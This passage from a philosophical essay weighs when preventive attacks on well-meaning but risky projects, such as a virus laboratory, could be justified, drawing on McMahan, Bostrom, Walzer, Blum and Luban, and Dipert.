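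McMahan's position can also count against the attacker. If the virus would have escaped, the staff were mistaken through no fault of their own and may have been liable. If it would never have escaped, they threatened nobody, and the raiders killed people who had kept all their rights, however convincing the intelligence was. If each laboratory has, as before, one chance in a thousand of causing two million deaths, we should expect one accident among a thousand laboratories. A government that raided them all would kill staff who may have been liable at about one site and staff who had never been liable at the other 999.

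The thousand laboratories all imposed the same risk, but McMahan argued in 2005 that imposing a risk is not enough to make someone liable. He imagines that the conscientious driver's car veers towards another driver instead of a pedestrian. Both drivers imposed the same risk by driving, but only the one whose car veered is about to kill somebody, and most people would say that only she is liable.

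McMahan's later work on preventive war appears to relax this requirement, since he thinks a man who is merely considering a murder can be liable for raising his victim's risk. But that man is already blameworthy for what he is considering. For blameless soldiers to be liable, McMahan again requires that they would really have fought. A soldier who would have refused the order is not liable, even if no attacker could have known he would refuse. By the same reasoning, blameless laboratory staff are liable only if the accident was really going to happen.

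Even if imposing a risk were enough to make the staff liable to attack, we would still have to decide how much force could be used against them. Each person living across the border faces only a tiny extra chance of death, and nobody may shoot a careful motorist for imposing a risk that small. Together, though, these risks amount to 2,000 expected deaths. Anyone who thinks that risk alone creates liability has to say whether the risk to each person or the expected total sets the limit on force. Thomson does not settle this, because she leaves open what one may do to a person who will only probably cause harm.

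The staff of a safe laboratory might still be responsible for making it look dangerous. McMahan imagines a horror-film fan whose friends hire a large actor to burst in and pretend to murder him. The fan, who unexpectedly has a pistol, shoots the actor dead. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the actor was liable to be killed merely for trying to frighten someone, since he posed no real threat. He thinks any case for the actor's liability depends on the actor being at fault.

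But McMahan suggests that people who knowingly make others afraid may lose some protection without fully losing their right not to be attacked. They may have no right to kill those who attack them by mistake, or they may have less reason to complain, so that their deaths count somewhat less when judging whether an attack is proportionate. This could apply to a director who turned inspectors away for no good reason, but not to her cleaners, who had no say in the matter.

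### The promise of a cure

The laboratory exists to make a vaccine, whereas the conscientious driver was only going to the cinema. McMahan tests whether a good purpose matters by imagining the same careful person driving an ambulance to an accident. He thinks she is still liable, though many of us hesitate to say that the pedestrian may kill her, because reaching the accident is not important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian on the way, and she will in fact kill this one unless he stops her. McMahan also sees no principled place to draw a line between the ambulance driver and someone taking a sick child to the doctor, a sick dog to the vet or a paper to a philosophy colloquium.

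A purpose can protect someone from liability only if it would justify the harm that actually results. McMahan's example is a pilot in a just war who bombs a military target on the border of a neutral country, knowing that the explosion will also kill some civilians in that country. If the target is important enough, the pilot is justified given all the facts, and so is not liable.

This sets a high standard for the director. If the virus escapes before the vaccine is ready and kills two million people, the small chance of an escape may have been worth taking, but the vaccine saved nobody, so it cannot justify the deaths. If the research went on to save many more people than the leak had killed, she might be in the pilot's position. McMahan argues that the civilians may shoot the pilot down even though the pilot is justified, because people do not always have to let themselves be killed for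 the sake of others. Outsiders, he argues, must stay neutral. Similarly, a country whose own people were going to die in the leak might be allowed to defend them, while a distant ally would have to stay out.

### What a warning changes

The man with the rigged phone is no longer innocent if someone warns him in time. Once he has good reason to believe that pressing the button will set off a bomb, he is both responsible and culpable for what happens if he presses it.

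The director was responsible before anyone warned her, because she knew her work was risky. A credible warning can put her at fault if she doesn't take it seriously, but she need not agree with it. Suppose the neighbour's scientists write to her that her air filters fail in damp weather. If she tests the filters, finds that the scientists are right and carries on anyway, she is reckless in the Model Penal Code's sense of consciously ignoring a serious risk. If she throws the letter away unread, she is at least negligent. If she tests the filters carefully, finds nothing wrong and publishes her results, she is arguably as blameless as she was before the warning, even if her test missed the fault.

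On one understanding of foreseeability that Burri examines, a harm is foreseeable if it would come as no surprise, and people who impose a risk of such harm without a weighty reason are at fault. After a credible warning, a leak through the filters should no longer surprise the director, and she can't reasonably treat one as a freak event until she has looked into the warning.

To have this effect, a warning should come from people who know the subject and include evidence that the director can check. Otherwise, a hostile state could turn its rival's scientists into legitimate targets by sending them warnings. McMahan similarly objects to the view that soldiers on their base become liable as soon as another state declares its surprise attack an act of war. He calls this "moral alchemy", because the soldiers have done nothing to change their moral status. If a laboratory is safe, a director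 who ignores a plausible warning may be at fault, but she still threatens nobody. A government that keeps its evidence secret to protect its spies can't fairly call the director reckless for not acting on it.

Warnings seldom reach everyone involved. A letter may go to a facility's director and perhaps a minister, but not to the technicians. If the work continues, the two people warned may be reckless, while 200 of their colleagues remain as blameless as before.

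### Who is within reach of an attack?

A minister who reads a warning about dangerous virus research and keeps funding it may be more responsible for the risk than anyone in the laboratory. Her distance from the virus does not necessarily preserve her right not to be attacked. McMahan compares an official whose dishonest legal arguments enable interrogators to torture suspects with the mother of a murderer. Both contribute to a wrong from a distance, but he thinks the official is liable and the mother is not, even though she could have foreseen a tiny chance that her child would kill. He does not say in general which causal links make a person responsible, but a minister who orders and funds dangerous research is much more like the official than the mother.

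An attack on the laboratory would not harm the minister, just as a preventive war rarely reaches the leaders who plan an aggression. McMahan thinks attacking such leaders would probably be counterproductive and would weaken a useful convention against assassination. The attackers strike soldiers instead, and in 2006 he thought many of them had much the same moral status as the boy with the dangerous genes. He found it somewhat plausible that volunteers share responsibility for the threat because they enlisted, but thought conscripts who knew nothing of the plan would bear very little.

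By 2012 McMahan was more willing to call these unmobilised soldiers liable to attack. He required that they had chosen to join, even if under some pressure, that they were ready to obey an order to fight, and that their government would order them to fight an unjust war unless someone prevented it. He needs the condition about choice to exclude schoolchildren whom the army will later conscript but who have not yet chosen anything.

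The laboratory's scientists come closest to meeting similar conditions. They chose the work, they will carry out the dangerous experiments, and we can suppose that one of these will cause the leak. The case for their liability is stronger than the case for the soldiers' in one respect, because many soldiers enlist under duress, which reduces their responsibility, and few scientists work under duress. But McMahan considers it more seriously wrong to risk having to kill people intentionally in an unjust war than to risk killing them by accident, which weakens the case against the scientists. The director and the senior staff who design the experiments would be more liable than a junior technician who follows their instructions. An accountant who will never handle the virus probably isn't liable at all.

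Guards and soldiers at the site don't make a leak more likely, and may make one less likely by keeping thieves out, yet attackers usually think of them as the obvious legitimate targets. Traditional just-war theory does not clearly permit attacking them. McMahan points out that soldiers are legitimate targets under the theory because they threaten others, and soldiers on their base in peacetime threaten nobody. If they are legitimate targets merely because they belong to the army, their liability no longer depends on what they do.

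The guards become a threat when they fire at the raiders, but only to their attackers. Thomson thinks that if one person may kill another in self-defence, the other may not fight back. On this view, if the laboratory is safe, the guards are defending innocent colleagues and may shoot. If it is about to leak and the scientists are liable, the guards are protecting an unjust threat. Neither the guards nor the raiders can know which is true.

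Suppliers vary even more in how responsible they are. A company that knowingly sells the laboratory defective filters contributes foreseeably to the danger, and the managers who approved the sale might be more responsible than most of the scientists. The firm that delivers lunch to the canteen does not contribute in any relevant way. Makers of ordinary laboratory equipment fall between the two, because they know that some of their customers handle dangerous material but cannot tell which will have an accident. Few suppliers would be in the building during an attack, and the managers who approved the sale of the filters almost certainly would not be.

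The people who live near the laboratory are bystanders on any of these accounts, because they neither chose the research nor carry it out. Thomson describes killing someone merely because he is in the way of your escape as riding roughshod over a bystander, and a government that bombs their street to hit the laboratory does something similar. Killing them could be justified only as the lesser evil.

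Because these groups mix, attackers usually can't choose which of them to hit. McMahan discusses a pilot who is about to bomb enemy soldiers on their way to a vicious siege. He learns that they are holding a few civilian hostages, whom they have dressed in uniform, so he can no longer tell them from the soldiers. McMahan argues that the pilot still need not intend the hostages' deaths, since killing them serves no purpose, but that he must judge whether he would kill too many of them. The laboratory's neighbour would have to make the same judgement with worse odds. Most of the pilot's targets are liable, but it could easily be that only a few people in the laboratory are.

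An attacker could avoid much of this difficulty by striking when the building is empty. McMahan regards Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a strong candidate for a justified preventive attack, partly because Israel struck on a Sunday, when the French engineers building it were away. He writes that the raid caused no casualties, though other accounts dispute this. Osirak was not yet running, whereas a laboratory that already holds live virus may need staff on duty at all times, and those working nights and weekends are unlikely to include the director.

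## Can the scale of a catastrophe justify killing people who have kept that right?

The cleaner at the virus laboratory and the people who live on the street outside have kept their right not to be killed. If the neighbouring country bombs the site anyway, it has to justify their deaths as the lesser evil.

An attacker may need the same justification for killing the scientists. In *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, Bazargan (2014) considers people who have good reason to think that the risk they impose on others is permissible, but are mistaken. An honest laboratory director could be one of them. Bazargan argues that such a person is liable only to the harm she risks causing multiplied by her degree of responsibility. If she risks causing one death and bears a tenth of full responsibility, she is liable to a harm a tenth as bad as death. Anyone who kills her needs the lesser-evil justification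 for the rest of the harm.

### Means, side effects and equipment

McMahan requires attackers who rely on this justification to save more people than they kill, because he thinks killing people is worse than letting them die. *The Limits of Self-Defense* calls the limit that applies here "wide" proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are not liable to be harmed.

How many more people the attackers must save depends on whether the deaths are a means to their goal or a side effect. Philosophers often compare two bomber pilots. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill the people next door. The terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. If the civilians were away, the tactical bomber's plan would still work, but the terror bomber's would fail. Many philosophers think it is worse to use people's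 deaths in this way than to cause them as a side effect. McMahan requires attackers to save more people when the deaths are a means, though he gives no ratio.

A raid that aims only to destroy the laboratory's equipment resembles the tactical bomber's attack, since the cleaner's death does not help stop the virus. But the scientists could use what they know to rebuild the laboratory, so an attacker who wants to stop the project for good also has a reason to kill them. Their deaths would then be a means of stopping the project, and the raid would have to save many more people to be justified. The same is true of a war that follows the raid, because armies win partly by killing soldiers on purpose.

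It may also matter whether the attacker creates a new danger or redirects an existing one. Kamm (2024) raises the possibility that it is permissible to turn a flood or an unmanned missile away from a large city towards a small town, even if it is wrong to save the city by killing people in some other way. Bombing a laboratory exposes people to a new danger rather than redirecting the virus, so whatever makes it permissible to divert a missile may not justify the bombing.

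Destroying equipment is much easier to justify than killing. McMahan imagines a diabetic in a coma who will die without insulin, and someone else who has plenty. He thinks you may steal what the diabetic needs. Saving one life is enough to override the owner's property rights, but not to justify killing the owner. Saboteurs who could disable the laboratory without hurting anyone would need a far smaller benefit to justify the attack than the pilots who bomb it. They would still have to count the deaths that the laboratory's vaccine would have prevented.

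McMahan thinks only near-apocalyptic harms could justify such killing in a preventive war, because he discounts the harms a war might avert as speculative, while the harms of fighting are almost certain. He therefore expects that a preventive war will rarely, if ever, be justified as the lesser evil. But he was writing about future aggression, and few aggressors threaten anything close to an apocalypse, whereas some accidents do. A reactor meltdown is much too small, but a pandemic might be large enough, and an AI system beyond human control might be worse still.

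### Bostrom's argument for force

Bostrom argues for readiness to strike in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about dangers of this size. He calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Humanity can't learn to manage such risks by trial and error, so he argues that it must act before a disaster happens and accept the expense and moral harm of doing so.

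In his example, a leading nanotechnology laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of structures with atomic precision. Experts can predict that it will be much easier to build tiny self-copying robots that destroy the biosphere than to build a reliable defence against them. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers. Unless someone controls the technology, it will spread to hostile states, hate groups and eventually lone individuals, one of whom will release the robots.

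Bostrom hopes that most countries would agree to limit and monitor the use of assemblers until a defence was ready. For those that refuse, he argues as follows:

1. The other states first put pressure on them to join.
2. If all persuasion fails, a coalition or a single powerful state threatens force and, if necessary, uses it.
3. The need to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides the usual prohibition on violating a country's sovereignty.
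4. A country that goes ahead without sufficient regulation commits an act of aggression, even if it has attacked nobody, because it endangers the world more than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions.
5. The attackers use enough force to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and no more. It may be appropriate for them to compensate the country's people, many of whom bear little or no responsibility for what their leaders did.

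Bostrom calls this pre-emptive action, though it is preventive in the sense used here, and he thinks it is a duty. Most philosophers who take rights seriously hold that a lesser-evil justification permits people to act without obliging them to, although Helen Frowe has argued that it does oblige them in nearly all cases.

The fourth step is the weakest. The comparison with missiles may be right about the size of the risk, but aggression usually means attacking someone, and the country has only carried on with its research. If dangerous research counts as aggression, any government that is afraid enough of a foreign project can claim to be defending itself. Bostrom doesn't need this step, because he already says in the third that preventing the catastrophe outweighs the country's rights.

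The argument also has a narrow scope. Bostrom applies it to an extreme case in which failing to act would lead to catastrophe "with high probability", whereas the accidents that governments argue about may have a 1 or 2 per cent chance of happening. In his example, the catastrophe happens because somebody eventually misuses the technology on purpose, so even the most careful developer adds to the danger if its work helps assemblers to spread. But a country whose project is dangerous only because it might have an accident can remove the danger by working more safely, whether or not it joins the coalition.

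In the same paper, Bostrom treats accidents with nanotechnology as a smaller concern than malicious use, because engineers could guard against them, for example by making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. He adds that accidents and malicious use can be hard to separate, since military competition may force people to accept risks that good engineering would avoid. But his nanotechnology case does not settle whether states may attack a project that nobody will misuse.

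Another danger on Bostrom's list does fit a good-faith actor. Programmers might build a superintelligent machine and mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. Bostrom nevertheless thought in 2002 that developing superintelligence early was desirable because it could help reduce other risks. By his reasoning, an attack on such a project would therefore have sacrificed a large benefit, just as an attack on the laboratory may deprive the world of a vaccine.

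### Accidents in a vulnerable world

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains one, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His threshold for destruction is lower than extinction: the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

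Bostrom distinguishes several ways a technology could cause such a disaster. In the purely accidental one, the technology carries a hidden risk, and the people in charge go ahead because they wrongly believe it will do more good than harm. He counts a case as accidental only if they would still have gone ahead after all coordinating their decisions, so that the cause is bad luck and not rivalry. Force is an option only if an outsider sees a danger that the developers have missed or dismissed, as the laboratory's neighbour claims to have done.

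Bostrom's historical example is Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. The scientists expected an explosion of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Bostrom then imagines a worse case, "Castle Bravissimo". Suppose the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. Nobody in this story wants a catastrophe, yet he attributes the danger partly to the rivalry between the two sides. Destroying one side's project would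 leave the other side with a bomb that carried the same 1 per cent risk.

Bostrom discusses stronger global governance as a remedy. He considers a biological technology that a single malicious person could use to kill billions. A state that refused to adopt the necessary safeguards would be a "delinquent member of the international community", and other states would have grounds for complaint. An effective global institution could compel it to comply. For the purposes of his hypothesis, Bostrom adds, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in a dire emergency would also suffice. He is describing what would stabilise the world, and he explicitly offers no overall judgement on whether the benefits of such power would outweigh its dangers. The 2019 paper is more cautious than the earlier one, which described using force as a responsibility that nobody may shirk.

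### Counting the expected deaths

Even someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning has to ask whether an attack would save lives. On a bare count, it lowers the expected number of deaths only if

*p* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *N* > *D* + *e* × *W*

The left side is the number of deaths the attack is expected to prevent. It depends on the probability *p* of the accident, the chance *s* that the attack stops the project, the chance *r* that someone else then causes the same accident, and the number *N* of people at risk. The right side is the number of deaths the attack is expected to cause. It is the *D* deaths in the attack itself, plus the *W* deaths in a wider war multiplied by the chance *e* that the attack leads to one.

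Suppose a project has a 2 per cent chance of accidentally killing all 8 billion people on Earth. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, but if this prevents an accident, there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody else causes the same one later. The attack therefore prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 8 billion deaths in expectation, which is 32 million. It also kills 2,000 people and has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a billion, so it causes about 50 million deaths in expectation, more than it prevents.

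These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result:

| Chance of the accident (*p*) | Chance of a wider war (*e*) | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths caused | Does the attack lower expected deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 32 million | 50 million | No |
| 2% | 1% | 32 million | 10 million | Yes |
| 0.5% | 1% | 8 million | 10 million | No |

If the chance of an accident is 2 per cent, the attack passes only if the chance of a wider war is below about 3.2 per cent. If the chance of a wider war is 1 per cent, the chance of an accident must be above about 0.63 per cent. Few governments could know either figure that precisely.

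Every answer in the table would be the same if the strike killed 200,000 people instead of 2,000. When the feared accident is large enough, the deaths that first made the attack seem wrong almost disappear from the calculation, and the risk of a wider war decides the result. That risk can also decide the result when the feared accident is smaller. The raid on the virus laboratory described earlier would kill 300 people and save 1,000 in expectation. A 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 100,000 people would add 1,000 expected deaths, and the raid would no longer be proportionate.

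Simply counting deaths also favours the attacker more than the lesser-evil justification allows, because it treats killing as no worse than letting die. In the second row of the table, the attack prevents 3.2 deaths for each one it causes, so it would fail if we required it to save five people for each one it kills. The attacker might reply that it is less responsible for the deaths enemy forces would cause in a wider war. That is a reason to give those deaths less weight, but the attacker can't ignore them, because it foresaw them when it decided to strike.

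The formula leaves out any good the project would have done. It also assumes the danger stays the same if the project survives the attack or somebody else takes it up. Bostrom observes that one developer's caution helps only if less cautious developers don't rush to take its place. An attack that destroys the most careful project in a field could leave the work to people more likely to have an accident.

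### Very small chances of vast harm

Multiplying harms by their probabilities gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous. If a laboratory had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth, the expected loss would be about 8,000 lives. A raid that killed 300 people and had an even chance of ending the danger would then seem proportionate, provided it carried no risk of war. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be about eight lives, and the same raid would be grossly disproportionate. But nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented accident is one in a million or one in a billion.

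Including future generations makes this worse. Bostrom notes that counting them multiplies the harm of an existential disaster by a factor that depends on how much we discount future benefits. If future people would outnumber those now alive by a thousand to one, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is an expected loss of more than 8,000 lives. An attacker who assumed a long enough future could justify a raid on almost any laboratory this way.

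Blum and Luban call the general problem a "zero-infinity dilemma", a near-zero chance of an infinitely bad outcome. They think expected value is a deeply problematic guide in such cases and that a rule of avoiding the worst outcome may be better. But they note that governments followed neither rule when deciding where to put nuclear reactors, and instead accepted the favourable odds.

A rule of avoiding the worst outcome would not help to decide whether to attack. The worst outcome of leaving a dangerous project alone may be extinction, but an attack on a nuclear power could end in a disaster of comparable size. Bostrom rejects a similar rule because no choice eliminates every existential risk. The worst possible outcome is therefore the same whatever we do, and following the rule would mean enjoying the present as if we had no future.

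Under Vice-President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", which Blum and Luban criticise, the United States was to treat even a 1 per cent chance that Osama bin Laden would get a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Applied to the example in the table, this rule would raise the expected deaths prevented from 32 million to 1.6 billion. The attack would then pass the test even if it was certain to start a war that killed a billion people.

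Blum and Luban object that the United States would never let other countries attack its forces because of a 1 per cent chance that it would invade them. Their objection also applies to accidents, since a government that runs its own high-risk laboratories could not accept a rule that let any sufficiently worried neighbour bomb them.

Governments should not ignore small risks. The scientists behind Castle Bravo were confident in their calculation but missed something important, so when experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake may be much greater. But the attacker may also have made mistakes, such as underestimating the risk of nuclear war or overlooking the possibility that the attack will release the virus. An attacker who cites remote risks to justify an attack must also count the remote risks of the attack itself.

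An attack is not the last resort when more research might settle in time whether the feared catastrophe can happen. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists, had the possibility investigated, and the calculations indicated that it would not happen. Bostrom still counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, because people have to act on the probabilities they have. On that view, an outsider who knew of Teller's worry but not of the calculations would have had some reason to stop the project. But bombing it for that reason would have killed many people to prevent a reaction that was physically impossible.

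### Supreme emergency

Some philosophers reject this way of reasoning and think that rights hold regardless of the balance of harms, except in the most extreme cases. The best-known version is Walzer's account of "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. He allows an exception to the rule against deliberately attacking civilians when a danger is both imminent and much worse than an ordinary defeat, as when an enemy threatens to murder or enslave a whole people. Enemy occupation or the loss of some territory is not enough. He thinks that Britain faced such an emergency early in the Second World War, when bombing German cities was almost its only means of resisting the Nazis. In his view, a leader who orders such attacks does what is necessary but has "dirty hands", meaning that the leader is still guilty of a wrong.

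The worst accidents would be terrible enough to meet Walzer's standard, but few would be imminent. A 2 per cent chance of disaster sometime in the coming years is not an emergency in his sense. A reactor that will melt down tonight is an imminent danger, but it threatens to contaminate one region rather than destroy a whole people.

Walzer was also thinking of a country already at war with an aggressor. The laboratory's government has attacked nobody, and its own citizens would be among the first victims of a leak. If its research is the best hope of stopping a natural pandemic, the government might even cite that emergency as a reason to continue. John Rawls restricted the exception to societies that respect human rights, which prevented Nazi Germany from claiming it. That restriction would not settle a dispute over virus research between two governments that both meet his condition.

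Others think Walzer allows too much. Brian Orend argues that attacking civilians in a supreme emergency is still wrong, and that the emergency can at most excuse it, as extreme duress can excuse a desperate person. He objects that justifying such attacks would let states do what no individual may do, and would make the rules of fighting depend on whether the war is just. Igor Primoratz would reserve the exception for a "moral disaster", which he defines more strictly than Walzer defines a supreme emergency.

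Orend's position is of little use to a government planning a preventive attack. An excuse may reduce the blame for something people did in terror, but it doesn't give them permission beforehand. A government that has spent months studying satellite photographs of a laboratory will also struggle to argue that it acted under unbearable pressure.

### The risk a state must bear

Blum and Luban offer a less dramatic way to limit the use of force. States that fight to make themselves safer usually transfer some of the risk to other people, many of them innocent. Blum and Luban argue that a state must accept some risk itself, which they call "morally legitimate bearable risk", and that once its risk is down to that level, it may not make itself safer by endangering innocent outsiders.

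To find this level, they suggest imagining that you don't know where in the world you will live and asking which dangers would make a decent everyday life impossible, keeping in mind that calling a danger unbearable can justify harming others. This prevents citizens of a very safe country from insisting on perfect safety at the expense of others, and prevents anyone from telling people in a dangerous region to put up with whatever they are used to.

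Blum and Luban were writing about armed enemies, but their idea of bearable risk can also be used to distinguish between accidents. If a project has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, each person has a one-in-fifty chance of being killed by it. Nobody choosing without knowing where they would live would call that bearable. The virus laboratory is a harder case. If 40 million people live within reach of a leak and 2,000 deaths are expected, each person's chance of being killed is one in 20,000. People live with much larger dangers. Blum and Luban cite estimates that an American's annual chance of dying from cancer is about one in 500, compared with one in 3.5 million for a terrorist attack.

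They use such comparisons to detect inconsistency. People may reasonably fear some deaths more than others, but a state that demands far more protection from foreign enemies than from crime, disease or pollution is probably misjudging the risks. It may also prefer force because foreigners suffer much of the harm. The laboratory's neighbour could apply this test to its own research. If it permits equally dangerous work at home, its alarm about the work next door is hard to take seriously.

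Blum and Luban also say that a state must invest in defences before it uses force, to show it is willing to bear some of the burden itself. The neighbour, for example, might have to set up disease surveillance and plan for quarantine. There may be no such defence against a burning atmosphere, so this condition restrains attackers least when the catastrophe they fear is most severe.

They mention, without endorsing, a stricter principle that a state should take no violent measure against a foreign threat that it would not take against a similar one at home. A government would send police to close a dangerous laboratory in its own capital, but it can't send them across a border. It can still ask whether it would bomb the laboratory in its capital if the police couldn't get in and 300 of its own citizens were inside. If it would not, but would bomb a similar one abroad with 300 foreigners inside,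 it is probably valuing foreign lives too little.

### What the attacker owes, and whether its victims may resist

Even if an attack passes all these tests, the attacker owes compensation to the people whose rights it overrode. McMahan admits that compensating the dead is difficult, though perhaps not impossible. The attacker could at least support their families, treat the injured and pay for damaged homes.

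The attacker need not be the only one to pay compensation. In McMahan's insulin case, the thief owes the owner for what he took, but it might be fairer for the diabetic to pay, since he benefited. If a raid had prevented a pandemic, people in many countries would have benefited too, and their governments ought to share the cost of compensation. This would be hard to arrange, because after a successful raid there is no pandemic to show that the danger was real, and the country that was attacked will insist that there was never any danger.

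Whether the victims may fight back is more controversial. In his work on the tactical bomber, McMahan claims that civilians may shoot down a justified pilot whose bomb would kill them. He gives the bomber a crew of four in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*. Other philosophers, including Uwe Steinhoff, go further and argue that such a pilot can be liable to defensive attack.

The cleaner's right to resist presumably has limits. Suppose she could shoot down the only aircraft able to prevent a leak that would kill two million people. She would save herself and perhaps a few hundred others, but the two million would die. Even if she need not sacrifice herself for strangers, it doesn't follow that she may stop their rescue when so many will die. But if the laboratory is safe, nobody needs rescuing, and she may defend herself like any other innocent person. People she has good reason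 to trust have probably told her for years that it is safe.

Her government's own experts have told it the same, so its pilots will take off believing that they are defending innocent people against an unjustified attack. They could have good evidence for this belief even if they are wrong about the virus. An attacker should therefore expect a good-faith actor to resist, and should not assume that a wider war is unlikely merely because the target had no hostile plans.

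Destroying equipment is different from killing people here too. McMahan suggests that the owner of the insulin may have a duty to let the thief take it, even though he can claim compensation afterwards. Similarly, a director whose laboratory really is about to cause a pandemic ought to shut it down, and she would have no right to shoot saboteurs who came to disable it at night, when the building was empty.

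## How sure must an attacker be, and who may decide?

Saboteurs who disable the laboratory prevent a disaster if the virus is about to escape, but otherwise they only wreck the search for a vaccine. Nobody can know which is true when the saboteurs arrive, so a government thinking of sending them must decide how much evidence is enough, and whether the decision to attack is its own to make.

### Dipert's standard

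The philosopher Randall Dipert thinks that people who oppose preventive war are mostly worried about acting on poor evidence. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) imagines a state that knows, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that another state will attack it in two years. Only a first strike can prevent this, and far fewer people would die if the state struck now than if it waited. Dipert thinks the state may strike and probably must. He thinks people usually insist that a threat be imminent because real states never know the future so well, and can gather information and correct mistakes while they wait.

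He would permit a preventive attack if the threat to the state's existence is substantial, the enemy will attack eventually, its attack would be unjustified, and waiting seriously increases the danger. The state must have strong objective grounds for believing each of these things. The evidence must make the threat "all but certain" and come from sources that have usually been right. A more serious threat lowers the standard somewhat, but a "somewhat likely" threat is never enough.

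Dipert also gives a rough formula, *J* ∝ *P* × *H* × *W*. The justification for an attack (*J*) grows with the probability of the harm (*P*), its size (*H*) and the danger of waiting (*W*), but each of the three must exceed some minimum. The minimum for *P* means an enormous harm can't make up for a tiny probability, although it could when we simply counted expected deaths.

Dipert was writing about enemies, and almost no project meets his standard if we replace "the enemy will attack" with "the accident will happen". Even if the neighbour had perfect evidence that the laboratory has a one in a thousand chance of causing a pandemic, the pandemic would still be very unlikely. A looser standard would require the neighbour to be almost certain only that the risk is at least one in a thousand. That seems a more sensible way to treat accidents, but it would permit the thousand raids described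 earlier, of which only about one would prevent a leak.

Dipert used computer simulations to estimate how often preventive attacks can be mistaken before they increase total destruction. Pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some mostly copied their opponent's last move. Others also struck first when the opponent was about to attack, but sometimes struck an opponent who wasn't. With some settings, striking first reduced total destruction, but it had the opposite effect if much more than 10 per cent of cases were mistaken. Dipert therefore suggests that a preventive attacker should be right roughly 90 per cent of the time, though he says the figure depends heavily on the settings.

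A government that carried out the thousand raids would be right only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Striking first also helped in the simulations because it weakened the enemy's attacks or forced the enemy to stop fighting. A good-faith actor is not an enemy, so neither benefit applies, and the simulations offer little support for attacking one.

### Evidence about an accident that has never happened

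The neighbour can find good evidence for some of its claims, such as which virus the laboratory holds, whether the air filters fail in damp weather and how often workers have had narrow escapes. It is harder to estimate the probability that a faulty filter will lead to a pandemic, because the virus must get out, infect somebody, spread beyond that person's household and then spread faster than the health authorities can contain it. If two experts differ by a factor of three about the chance of each of these four steps, their final estimates can differ by a factor of 81.

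A good safety record doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the neighbour puts the chance of a disastrous leak at one in a thousand per year, the director puts it at one in a million, and similar laboratories have operated for a combined 1,000 years without such a leak. The chance of a record that clean was 37 per cent if the neighbour is right and 99.9 per cent if the director is right. The record therefore favours the director's estimate, but by less than three to one.

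Dipert's demand for sources with a good record is especially hard to meet here. An engineer may have correctly predicted many pump failures, but nobody has a record of predicting kinds of accident that have never happened. Evidence that a reactor's cooling is failing comes closest to meeting the standard, because engineers have seen reactors overheat and can measure the temperature. The neighbour of a laboratory or an AI developer will seldom have evidence that good.

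When competent people disagree, Dipert recommends looking at what other governments believe. He thinks a state that can't persuade many like-minded states, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, probably hasn't met the standard. He gives international approval no other role in the morality of war. In the laboratory case, the most useful opinions would come from virologists who work for neither government.

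Waiting for agreement can be dangerous. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, point out that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that stopping it had become harder. Conclusive evidence of a leak from the laboratory may arrive only when people fall ill. This is a good reason to act before anyone is certain, but the neighbour can ask for an inspection before it considers bombing. A one-in-a-thousand risk is ample reason to ask, because an inspection would do little harm if the laboratory turned out to be safe.

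### What went wrong over Iraq

The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq chiefly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that had to be destroyed. United Nations inspectors, who returned to Iraq in late 2002 and left days before the invasion, had found no stockpiles. *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) recounts that the search after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. Dipert adds that Iraq also lacked facilities it could quickly have converted to make such weapons.

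A false belief can still be reasonable. Dipert thinks it was highly rational in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, though he admits this is debatable. But he isn't convinced that chemical weapons alone were enough of a threat to justify a war, and he thinks the evidence for biological or nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short.

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered all three kinds, which made it easy to treat evidence of the lesser danger as evidence of the greater. The laboratory's neighbour could make the same mistake. A minister could easily call the laboratory "unsafe" because its filters leak, and then treat proof of the leak as proof that it would start a pandemic.

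Dipert also warns that intelligence services tend to conform and that politicians feel bound by what they have already said. A prime minister who has called a laboratory an intolerable danger will find it hard to say later that it is safe. Dipert endorses a practice, which he attributes to the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, of giving each claim a probability of being wrong, based on how often similar information from the same sources has been wrong before.

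Agreement among allies was not a reliable check. Dipert counts the opposition of Russia, France, Germany and Mexico as evidence against the war, yet he thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to pass his test. If so, the test is too easy, because allies may be reading the same faulty reports or may want to please a powerful friend.

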